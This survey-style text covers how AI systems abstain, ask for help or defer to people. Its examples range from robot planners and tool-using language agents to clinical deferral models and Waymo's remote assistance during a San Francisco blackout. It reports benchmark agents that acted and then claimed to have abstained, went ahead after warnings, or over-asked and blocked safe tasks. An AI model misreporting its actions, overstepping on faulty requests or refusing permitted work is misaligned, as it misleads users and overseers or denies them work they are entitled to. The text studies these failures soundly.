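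The guarantee improves slowly with the number of rounds, T. If n numbers describe each input, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the rate of asking as T^(−1/(4n+2)). Reducing the second bound tenfold takes about a million times as many rounds when n is 1, and about 10^42 times as many when n is 10. These are upper limits, so a real agent could do much better, but they give no practical assurance that a complex agent will soon need less help.

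The agent's actions may also influence later inputs, but its regret is measured against a mentor who faces those same inputs. If the agent steers itself into a situation where even the mentor would probably fail, getting there does not add to its regret. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether any method can keep both regret and requests for help low when the agent is responsible for the states it reaches and gets only one attempt.

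## Experiments with agents that can stop or ask

A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may find two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that decides when such a robot should act and when it should ask a person. A language model proposes the robot's next action, and a threshold set by conformal prediction determines whether the robot carries it out.

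### From candidate actions to a question

KnowNo handles each step as follows:

1. The language model writes four candidate actions, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring single letters avoids a bias against actions that take more words to describe.
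3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold. These options form a conformal set, which contains the right option in at least a chosen share of scenarios.
4. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks a person to choose from the set, and the person stops the task if the right option is missing.

Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. A plan can then fail only if the set of actions omits the right one, so sets that contain it 85% of the time give a planning success rate of at least 85%. The researchers calibrate on 400 labelled scenarios and want this guarantee to hold with 99% confidence for that particular calibration set, not just on average over possible calibration sets. To guarantee 85%, they therefore have to set the calibration target at about 89%.

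This rule differs from Chow's. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the model gives two options scores of 0.78 and 0.22, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If it gives one option 0.40 and four others 0.15 each, only the first stays and the robot acts, although its top choice is much more likely to be wrong than in the first case. The guarantee still holds because it is an average over all scenarios. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the method keeps the average set as small as possible, but this does not minimise the number of questions. Ren and colleagues leave that goal to future work.

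### One threshold for a whole task

KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks because the steps of a task are not independent. Someone labels the right action at every step, and the task's score is the lowest score the model gave to any of these actions. If the right actions in a three-step task scored 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the task's score is 0.3, and any threshold up to 0.3 would have kept the right action in the set at all three steps.

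If the threshold is calibrated on these task scores for a 75% success rate, the set will contain the right action at every step in at least 75% of new tasks. The robot applies the same threshold at each step and doesn't need to know what comes later. The method requires the tasks to be independent, but not the steps within a task.

At each step of the calibration tasks, all earlier actions were right. This is enough for the guarantee, because a robot whose sets always contain the right action will, with the person's help, keep taking right actions. The first set that omits the right action counts as a failure of the whole task. The guarantee therefore limits how often tasks fail, but not how much damage a failed task does.

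### Task success against the help rate

For an agent like this, the counterpart of the coverage–risk curve plots task success against the help rate. Changing the permitted failure rate moves the robot along this curve, much as changing the threshold does for a classifier. But the success rate includes tasks that a person rescued, so the failure rate is not a selective risk. It is closer to the unconditional error rate, although it also counts tasks that the person stopped before the robot did anything wrong.

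Ren and colleagues first drew this curve for a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls, following instructions such as to move "a few blocks". They varied the permitted failure rate from 25% to 1%. Their main comparison was Simple Set, which uses the same scores but adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a target. KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set for the same success rate, up to 24% less at some success rates when instructions were most ambiguous. A third method, which gave the model 20 different prompts, also did well when the required success rate was low. But it took 20 times the computation, and sometimes none of the 20 answers was right, so asking for more help stopped improving its results.

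The next table gives results for two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, which the instructions only partly revealed. The other picked up and put away objects in an office kitchen, and each task required a single planning decision.

| Robot and method | Plan right | Task succeeded | Steps with help | Tasks with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
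| Food sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% | 67% |

In food sorting, KnowNo asked for help in 92% of 50 trials. The robot worked alone in only four, too few to show how reliable it is without help. KnowNo's success rate was 36 percentage points higher than with never asking, which works out to about 2.6 assisted tasks for each extra success. The ratio was 2.9 for Simple Set. In the kitchen, it was 2.7 for KnowNo and 3.4 for Simple Set.

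In the kitchen, the plans met the 85% target, but only 76% of tasks succeeded, because the guarantee does not cover dropped objects or errors in perceiving the scene. In a test without the physical robot, KnowNo also met the planning target with GPT-3.5, whose scores were biased towards options D and E. It needed help in 86% of tasks with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with the original model, PaLM 2. A poor confidence score therefore makes the system ask for help more often but does not make it fail more often, as long as the person answers correctly.

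### Handing over within a budget

KnowNo fixes the success rate and lets the amount of help vary as needed to reach it. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) instead sets a limit on human interventions, as in the fixed-coverage version of Chow's problem. Its method is for robots that learn by imitating a supervisor, who can take control when the robot gets into difficulty.

A learned rule uses the budget in novel situations, where the robot has no demonstrated behaviour to imitate, and in risky ones, where it has low confidence that it will complete the task. This distinction resembles the earlier one between unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs, and a designer may need both checks for the same reason.

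Each handover also gives the robot a new example to learn from, so asking for help now may make later requests unnecessary. A curve that plots success against the amount of help would not show this benefit if it were measured on a robot that no longer learns.

*ThriftyDAgger* includes a study in which ten people each supervised three robots while doing a separate task that required concentration. With ThriftyDAgger, human performance was 58% higher and robot performance 80% higher than with the next best algorithm, and the burden on the supervisor was lower. These estimates are imprecise with only ten participants, but the study measured how handovers affected the supervisor's other work, which a help rate doesn't measure.

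### An option to quit

Language agents that use software tools often have no calibrated threshold for abstaining. The simplest way to let them abstain is to tell them in the prompt that they may. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools' responses. The tools included bank accounts, health records and door locks. The user's request was always well-meant but left out something important, and the environment was designed to make mistakes likely.

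Bonagiri and colleagues compared three prompts on 12 models. The first was an ordinary prompt for agents. The second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third also required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A researcher who did not know the test tasks wrote the third prompt. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

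On average, the option to quit alone raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by less than 0.01, while the explicit instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table compares the ordinary prompt with the explicit instructions for five of the models.

| Model | Quit rate with instructions | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
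| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 |

The small average loss of helpfulness came from the six proprietary models, which lost 0.10 on average. The six open-weight models gained 0.04 on average, although most of them rarely quit. GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its helpfulness score.

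Quitting also can't explain all of the safety gains. Llama 3.3 70B's average safety score rose by 0.12, but it quit in only 2% of tasks. Even if every quit had turned a score of 0 into a 3, the average would have risen by only 0.06. The instructions may have made the models more careful in tasks they finished, or the rest of the gain may be noise from the simulated tools and the model judge.

Since every request in the test was underspecified, quitting was often sensible. Claude 4 Sonnet could quit almost three-quarters of the tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, partly because its helpfulness was already low. The study doesn't show how often these instructions would make an agent quit a clear and harmless task.

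### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AgentAbstain* measures both kinds of mistake by testing each model on pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the agent should complete it. The other has a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification. In one changed task, the agent has to write a briefing from an approved 2024 policy document, but the official registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

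The benchmark has 263 such pairs in 42 simulated environments. In 166 pairs, the agent can find the fault before it uses any tool, because the request leaves out a detail, is ambiguous, contradicts itself or has unusually high stakes, or because the agent lacks the right tools. In the other 97, the fault appears only during the task, when a tool fails, sources disagree or the agent discovers a new risk.

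In half of the pairs, the user asks for an action that changes something, such as sending an email, and in the rest only for information. When the user asks for an action, the evaluation checks a log of the agent's actions as well as its final message. GPT-5.4 judges the messages. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 196 of 200 responses in one check and 78 of 80 in another, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the main results.

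Paired accuracy gives a model credit for a pair only if it handles both the sound task and the faulty one correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25% on average. The 17 models scored between 33.0% and 59.5%. On average, they were right on 80.6% of sound tasks and 59.1% of faulty ones.

If success on the two tasks in a pair were unrelated, these averages would give a paired accuracy of about 48%. The actual average was 45.7%, so whether a model completes the sound version of a task barely predicts whether it will stop on the faulty version. Average paired accuracy was highest when models lacked a necessary tool (67%) and lowest when sources disagreed (28%).

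The agents abstained about equally often on faulty tasks that would change something (63%) and faulty tasks that only involved providing information (62%). Under the stopping rule for sequences, an agent should need more certainty before a step that it can't undo, but these agents showed no sign of adjusting for this.

The paper's claim that no model scores above 60% depends on the software that connects each model to its tools. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1% with Anthropic's software and 64.1% with another program, OpenClaw, though the service that ran the model also changed. Outcomes also varied by chance across three runs of GPT-5.5, changing at least once on 16% of faulty tasks, although overall paired accuracy stayed between 52.6% and 55.1%.

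### Two models with the same score

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same paired accuracy. Among pairs that both models attempted, Gemini alone was right on 35 and Opus alone on 36. But Gemini fails mostly by acting when it should stop, while Opus acts when it should stop about as often as it stops when it should act.

| Model | Right on sound tasks | Right on faulty tasks | Paired accuracy | d′ | c |
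|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 2.06 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% | 0.99 | 0.54 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which treats the evidence for abstaining as two bell curves, one for sound tasks and one for faulty tasks. The distance between their centres in standard deviations, d′, measures how well a model tells the tasks apart, as AUROC does for a confidence score. If the curves have equal widths, Gemini 3.1 Pro's d′ corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93 and GPT-4o's to about 0.76. The criterion c describes where the model sets its threshold for abstaining. It is zero for a neutral model and positive for one that leans towards acting.

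Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to separate the tasks slightly better than Opus 4.7, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Their thresholds differ much more clearly. The values in the table imply that Opus abstains on about 80% of faulty tasks and 19% of sound ones, while Gemini abstains on about 68% and 6%.

Half of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, and at that rate choosing Opus over Gemini adds about 1.1 needless abstentions for each additional justified one. If only one task in 20 were faulty, it would add about 21. Gemini would then be the better choice unless acting on a faulty request was more than about 21 times as bad as stopping on a sound one. Paired accuracy doesn't reflect how bad each error is or how common faulty requests are in practice.

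### Acting after the warning

The action log shows whether an agent stopped or only claimed to have stopped. The table shows how the 17 models behaved on faulty tasks.

| Behaviour on a faulty task | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Stopped and told the user | 59.9% |
| Stopped without telling the user | 17.8% |
| Neither stopped nor raised the problem | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have abstained | 2.6% |

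The outcome in the last row occurred in 115 runs. For GPT-5.1, it occurred in about one in ten faulty tasks that asked for an action. A user who read only the agent's message would believe that nothing had changed. Similarly, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million without proper grounds, and the payments failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

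The benchmark counts a silent stop as a failure because the user does not learn what went wrong. This is reasonable if the user has to take over, but a silent stop does much less harm than a mistaken payment. Counting silent stops as correct would raise the best paired accuracy to 74.7%. Kimi K2.5 stopped silently more than any other model, and its paired accuracy would rise from 33.5% to 57.6%.

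A separate analysis covers the 1,637 runs in which the fault appeared only during the task. Agents abstained correctly in 62.6% of these runs. In 27.6%, nearly three-quarters of the failures, the agent went ahead after a tool had returned the warning sign. In another 8.6%, the agent never came across the warning, and in 1.2% it acted before the warning could appear.

*AgentAbstain* interprets this as a failure to act on a known problem. That interpretation is clearly right in some runs, as when GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced its contents. But a warning in a tool's output doesn't prove that the model recognised it as a reason to stop. If the model missed the warning's significance, its confidence score could stay high, and a threshold on that score would not stop it. If the model recognised the problem but carried on, a check outside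 the model might still prevent the action.

Gemini 3.1 Pro never reached the warning in 13.7% of its runs, compared with only 1.0% for Opus 4.7. A stricter threshold on the available evidence wouldn't help in these runs, because the agent hadn't found the problem. It would need to check more before acting.

### Checks outside the model

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested a check that runs between the model's decision to use a tool and the tool itself. It looks for three kinds of gap instead of relying on a confidence score:

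- **Specification gap:** the request lacks something the tool requires. An agent told to give Sarah a bonus can't know which of two Sarahs the user means.
- **Authority gap:** the action is important enough to need approval, and the user hasn't approved it. A separate language model reads the conversation and looks for that approval.
- **Verification gap:** the agent can't confirm the state of the system. After a restart, for example, the check looks up to five times for evidence that the server is running again.

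When the check finds a gap, the agent should ask for the missing detail or approval, make one limited attempt to verify the state, or hand over to a person. The evaluation uses three rates. The safety rate is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the system blocks the action or warns about it. The usability rate is the share of safe scenarios that the agent completes without needless questions. The informed refusal rate is the share of blocks in which the system states what is missing.

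Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 144 simulated scenarios about bonuses, servers and databases. The ordinary prompt told the agent to work efficiently and not to delay. A cautious prompt told it to avoid guessing and to confirm sensitive operations. The third setting added the external check. Each cell below gives the safety rate, then the usability rate.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt | External check |
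|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With the cautious prompt, GPT-4o kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given, and completed only one of 24 safe scenarios. The same prompt improved both rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A designer therefore can't predict the effect of such a prompt without testing it on the model in use. With the external check, all seven models had safety rates between 87.5% and 91%. The software wrote the message for every block, so each message included what was missing.

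The improvement in usability may not come from the check, because the prompt for that setting also added an instruction not to ask again about an action the user had already approved. That instruction alone could have fixed the repeated questions, and the study doesn't test adding it to the cautious prompt without the check.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. The 144 scenarios are 24 original situations plus five paraphrases of each, which suggests that the 24 safe scenarios come from only four situations. A usability rate of 92% means the agent completed 22 of the 24 safe scenarios.

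For both prompts, a language model judged safety from the agent's final message alone, so an agent that acted and then claimed to have waited would count as safe. *AgentAbstain* found that agents sometimes do this. For verification gaps, a warning also counts towards the safety rate, even though the agent has already acted.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining 9% to 12.5% of hazardous scenarios to agents that refused before calling a tool, which the check could not record. This explanation seems incomplete, because such a refusal is safe and should have counted as a block.

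### From single settings to a curve

The robot experiments measure success at a range of help rates. The tests of language agents mostly compare models at whatever threshold their training and prompt produce. A model can then rank low because it is bad at telling sound tasks from faulty ones or because it acts too readily, and only the first problem is hard to fix.

In *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3 Flash's paired accuracy rose from about 40% to 62.9% when the researchers told it to be more careful, above the best result for any model in the main comparison. Two repeat runs without the instruction scored 44.0% and 46.4%, so part of the gain may be noise or a difference in how the provider ran the model. The researchers knew what kinds of fault the benchmark contained when they wrote the stronger of their two cautious instructions, so a designer without that knowledge might gain less.

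A full curve would not require many more runs. Abstaining ends the task in this benchmark, so an evaluator who recorded a confidence score before every important action could try any threshold on the same runs. The curve would show whether one model is better than another at every level of caution or only at its default level.

Such a curve would still describe simulated work. The environments in *AgentAbstain* have between 3 and 29 tools, and nothing in them changes unless the agent changes it. In a real booking system, another customer can take the last seat after the agent checks availability but before it buys, so a request that the agent correctly judged to be sound can become faulty.

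The newest language models in these tests include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, and past changes between versions give little basis for predicting their results. GPT-5.5 separated sound from faulty tasks better than GPT-5.4, but it had a stronger bias towards acting, and its accuracy on faulty tasks was 61.1%, down from 67.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro separated the tasks about as well as V3.2, but its accuracy on faulty tasks was 42.8%, down from 52.1%.

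## When a person takes over: deferral rules, trials and records from use

The robot experiments with KnowNo relied on the assumption that the person answering a request for help is always right. Real people make mistakes and have limited time. Handing over a case therefore helps only if the person is likely to do better on it than the model, and by enough to justify the time they spend.

### Comparing the model with the person

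Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, h the probability that the person's answer would be right, and k the cost of the person's time, on a scale where an error costs 1. The expected cost is 1 − p if the model answers and 1 − h + k if the person does. The system should therefore defer when

h − k > p.

Chow's rule treats the loss from abstaining as a constant c. Here that loss is 1 − h + k, which can vary from case to case.

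Suppose a model is 80% likely to be right about a mole on a patient's skin and the doctor is 75% likely to be right. A system with a fixed threshold of 90% would hand the case to the doctor. Over 100 such cases, the doctor would make about 25 errors, compared with 20 for the model, and would spend time on every case. A 90% threshold would instead suit a doctor who is right 95% of the time and whose time per case is valued at 0.05 of an error.

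The table shows who decides under each rule for 1,000 invented cases, with k = 0.02.

| Kind of mole | Cases | Model right | Doctor right | Fixed threshold of 90% | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 700 | 98% | 97% | Model | Model |
| Unpigmented | 100 | 80% | 75% | Doctor | Model |
| Partly hidden | 150 | 70% | 90% | Doctor | Doctor |
| Changed since the last visit | 50 | 92% | 99% | Model | Doctor |

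The model alone would make 83 errors and the doctor alone about 62. The fixed threshold sends 250 cases to the doctor and leaves 58 errors, while the deferral rule sends only 200 and leaves about 50. A designer who compared only overall accuracy would have given every case to the doctor, who is more accurate than the model on average.

### Training a model with its fallback

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, also use the example of a model that is bad at detecting unpigmented melanomas and a doctor who is even worse. They propose "learning to defer", which trains the model on the loss of the whole system instead of charging a fixed penalty for each abstention:

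loss = Σ [(1 − s)·ℓ(model) + s·ℓ(person)].

The sum is over the training cases, s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers, and ℓ is the loss from the model's or the person's answer. If the person's loss is the same for every case, this is equivalent to training with a fixed penalty for abstaining.

In the simpler of the two versions, the designer keeps an existing yes-or-no classifier and picks two thresholds on its score. The system answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and it defers in between. In the other version, a network outputs both a prediction and a probability of deferring, and training adjusts the two together.

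A doctor may also misdiagnose some groups of patients more often than others, and a model trained this way should defer less often for those groups. Madras and colleagues report that learning to defer made the combined system more accurate and less biased, but they simulated the human decisions because real ones were hard to obtain. Their experiments show that the method can exploit patterns in simulated errors, but don't show whether real people's errors are predictable enough for this to work.

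Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat deferral as one more class. The network's outputs for all the classes and for deferral add up to 1. For a training case with correct answer y and human decision m, the loss is

−log q_y − [m = y]·log q_defer,

where q_y is the output for the correct class, q_defer is the output for deferral, and [m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. If the person was wrong, training raises only the output for the correct class. If the person was right, it raises both outputs, which then compete.

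With enough data and a flexible enough network, the deferral output approaches h/(1 + h), and each class's output approaches that class's probability divided by 1 + h. For the mole with p = 0.80 and h = 0.75, the top class gets 0.80/1.75 = 0.46 and deferral gets 0.75/1.75 = 0.43, so the network answers. Choosing the largest output gives the right decision without a threshold. This loss leaves out the cost of the person's time, but a more general version can include a cost for each case.

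A designer could instead train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where this fails. The cases form two groups. The person is always right on the larger group, but no straight line can separate its classes correctly. A straight-line classifier trained on all the cases will probably fit neither group. If the designer trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, the rule can send the larger group to the person and the classifier can fit the smaller one. Experiments gave only limited support to a similar argument, the exam analogy for SelectiveNet, so a large network may gain less from joint training than a simple classifier does.

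*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out a theoretical weakness in this loss and in its extensions to several experts. Even if some classifier of the chosen type could avoid every error with the experts' help, training with these losses may not find it.

### Data on human decisions

Both methods need the input, the correct answer and the person's decision for each training case. If a hospital records only the doctor's diagnosis and treats it as the correct answer, the doctor appears to be right every time. Mozannar and Sontag's loss would then train the network to defer every case to the doctor. The correct answers have to come from another source, such as biopsies.

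The records must also contain enough decisions on each kind of case. With 100 decisions on unpigmented moles, the standard error of the doctor's measured accuracy is about 4 percentage points, so the designer could barely tell 75% from 80%. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. This gives more data, but the resulting h describes a typical person and may be wrong for the doctor who takes over.

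### Tests on clinical records

CoDoC, developed by Google DeepMind and Google Research, learns when to use an existing diagnostic model's output and when to defer to clinicians. Google DeepMind (2023) reports that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% on a large set of UK mammograms, compared with double reading, in which two people assess every mammogram and a further review settles their disagreements. CoDoC did not miss a larger share of cancers, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

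These results come from existing records, and Google DeepMind describes the settings as "hypothetical". They therefore depend on the assumption that clinicians would judge the deferred scans as they did when they read everything, which may not be true. If 1,000 mammograms contain 8 cancers and the system defers 340 scans that contain 7 of them, the share of cancers among the scans clinicians read rises from 0.8% to 2.1%. Readers who know this might become more suspicious and raise more false alarms. A prospective trial, in which clinicians receive only the deferred scans, could measure such changes.

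*AI clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) estimates a much smaller saving than CoDoC's for a chest X-ray aid that radiologists already used. They disagreed with the aid 6.5% of the time on average. The study estimates that its proposed system for predicting these disagreements would reduce clinicians' burden by 4.8%, even if 5% of disagreements on urgent findings received a second reading. The two savings are not directly comparable, because this one is relative to using the same aid without the predictions, while CoDoC's is relative to double reading.

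The study concludes that the system would work adequately if it raised fewer false alarms. When disagreements are rare, false alarms are hard to avoid. A predictor that caught 80% of the disagreements and wrongly flagged 10% of the other readings would flag about 145 of every 1,000 readings, and only 52 of those would be disagreements. A disagreement also doesn't show whether the radiologist or the aid was right, so predicting disagreements is not the same as predicting errors.

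### Whether the person is an independent check

A system that defers may still show the person its tentative answer. Suppose the model would be right on 60% of the deferred cases and a person working alone on 90%. If the person adopts the model's answer half the time, whether or not it is right, their accuracy falls to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%. A designer who measured h on people working alone would then make the system defer too often.

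*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. They were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. The table shows the share of answers that participants withheld without and with access to the AI's advice.

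| Experiment | Participants | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI model, on request | 314 | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b: stored wrong answers, on request | 310 | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 812 | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3: no ratings, reminders of the stakes | 843 | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4: advice appeared automatically | 853 | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

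The live model failed to respond to about 10% of requests in experiment 1a, but experiment 1b ruled out this technical problem as an explanation for the results. Experiment 4 suggests that advice can affect people even when they don't ask for it. Accuracy also fell, for instance from 28% to 10% in experiment 2 when no money was at stake.

When money was at stake, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining. Answering was therefore worthwhile only if they had at least a 50% chance of being right. In experiment 2, participants with AI access withheld only 2% of their answers and were right 17% of the time, so they lost more than 6 cents per question on average.

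Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change how sure people need to be before they answer. Another possible explanation, based on the confidence ratings, is that the advice made people overconfident without making them more willing to answer at a given level of confidence. With money at stake, average confidence was about 74 out of 100 with AI access, which would have justified answering. Without AI it was about 38, yet participants still answered 79% of the questions.

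The experiments did not study deferral, since no system had abstained and passed its hard cases to the participants. They also don't show how people respond to advice that is usually right. According to IBM Think, the paper has not yet been peer reviewed and did not test safeguards such as uncertainty labels. Still, the results are a reason to hide the model's tentative answer when a system defers, at least until the person has recorded their own. But hiding the answer also withholds any useful information it contains.

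### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn lasts from when the agent begins work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

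More experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approving each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by users' 750th session. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when necessary. A higher interruption rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean the agent is making more mistakes.

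Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic gives the most common reasons why it stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
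| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Some of these stops are not abstentions in the sense of selective prediction. An agent that needs a password has to stop even if it is certain what to do next. Claude itself sorted the stops into categories, and Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The agent asks more questions on complex tasks, which suggests that it responds to difficulty but doesn't show that the questions prevented errors.

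In Anthropic's data from other developers' agents, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason for the difference is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

### Remote help for driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, employs remote staff to respond to requests for help from its cars. They provide information or suggest a path, but the car's software does the driving and can reject their suggestions. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time. Each week, the company's 3,000 cars provide over 400,000 rides and drive over four million miles.

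These figures give an upper limit for the average amount of help. With seventy people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week. That is about 1.8 minutes per ride, or one hour per 340 miles. The true average is lower because staff also wait for requests and do other work, such as checking whether a car is clean or dealing with the aftermath of a collision.

The number of requests for remote assistance is not public. Aurora (2026), Waymo and five other operators replied to questions from US senator Edward Markey about remote assistance, but all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests would be a poor measure of its system's performance, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers. Many requests are therefore not handovers.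 A more useful number would be how often human advice changes what the car does, but Waymo withheld that too when Markey asked for it.

Human advice can be wrong too. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. This happened even though the operators say their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

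### How many people a fleet of agents needs

If 200 agents each ask for help once every two hours, they send 100 requests an hour. At three minutes each, these requests take 300 minutes of work an hour, which fully occupies five people. But a team of exactly five would fall steadily further behind, because requests arrive irregularly and staff can't make up the time they spend idle in quiet periods.

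The table uses a standard formula for waiting lines. It assumes that requests arrive at random and that the time to answer them varies around an average of three minutes.

| People on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 1 min 46 s |
| 7 | 32% | 29 s |
| 8 | 17% | 10 s |

Eight people seem to be enough, but only if the agents ask independently. Suppose a shared service fails, and every agent asks twice as often for an hour. The team receives 200 requests and can answer only 160, so about 40 are waiting at the end of the hour. A new request then waits about 15 minutes, and the backlog takes another 40 minutes to clear after the normal rate returns. If half of the agents ask at the same moment, the last one waits over half an hour, even if no other requests arrive.

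### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

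In a filing to California's public utilities commission, Waymo (2026) describes how the problem developed. Some signals had failed by noon, and the cars handled them without notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and in over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it overstates the number caused by delayed answers.

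Asking for confirmation may have been sensible for each car on its own, since an answer normally takes only seconds. But every request made the others wait longer, so deferring caused longer delays as more cars asked. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), calls the episode an "operational management failure" and not an apparent software failure. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request as independent.

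Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. Its staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there request help less often. Because the requests share a cause, one human decision can replace many. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. This reduces requests without making each car less cautious, but it also means fewer rides.

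### What would have happened without the handover

Suppose a log shows that a person made the right decision in 900 of 1,000 handovers. If the model would have been right in 850 of the 1,000, handing over avoided a net 50 errors. If the model would have been right in 950, handing over added a net 50 errors, but the log would look the same. Waymo acknowledges a similar problem with its cars' stops in its filing. Without an expert review of each stop, nobody can always be certain that the car needed the help it received.

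When a system defers to a person, its records don't normally show whether its own answer would have been right. For single answers, a designer can fix this by having the system record the answer it would have given, without showing it to the person, and comparing it with the correct answer once that is known. This is harder for actions, because an action that nobody takes has no outcome. If a car waits at a traffic light that is out until someone replies, its log doesn't show whether crossing immediately would have been safe. A simulation can estimate this, but the estimate is only as good as the simulation's model of the other traffic.

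Where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, the system could also hand over a random half of the cases close to the threshold and act alone on the rest. The difference in outcomes between the halves would measure the effect of handing over those cases. If handovers reduced the error rate from 10% to 5%, an experiment would need about 430 cases in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

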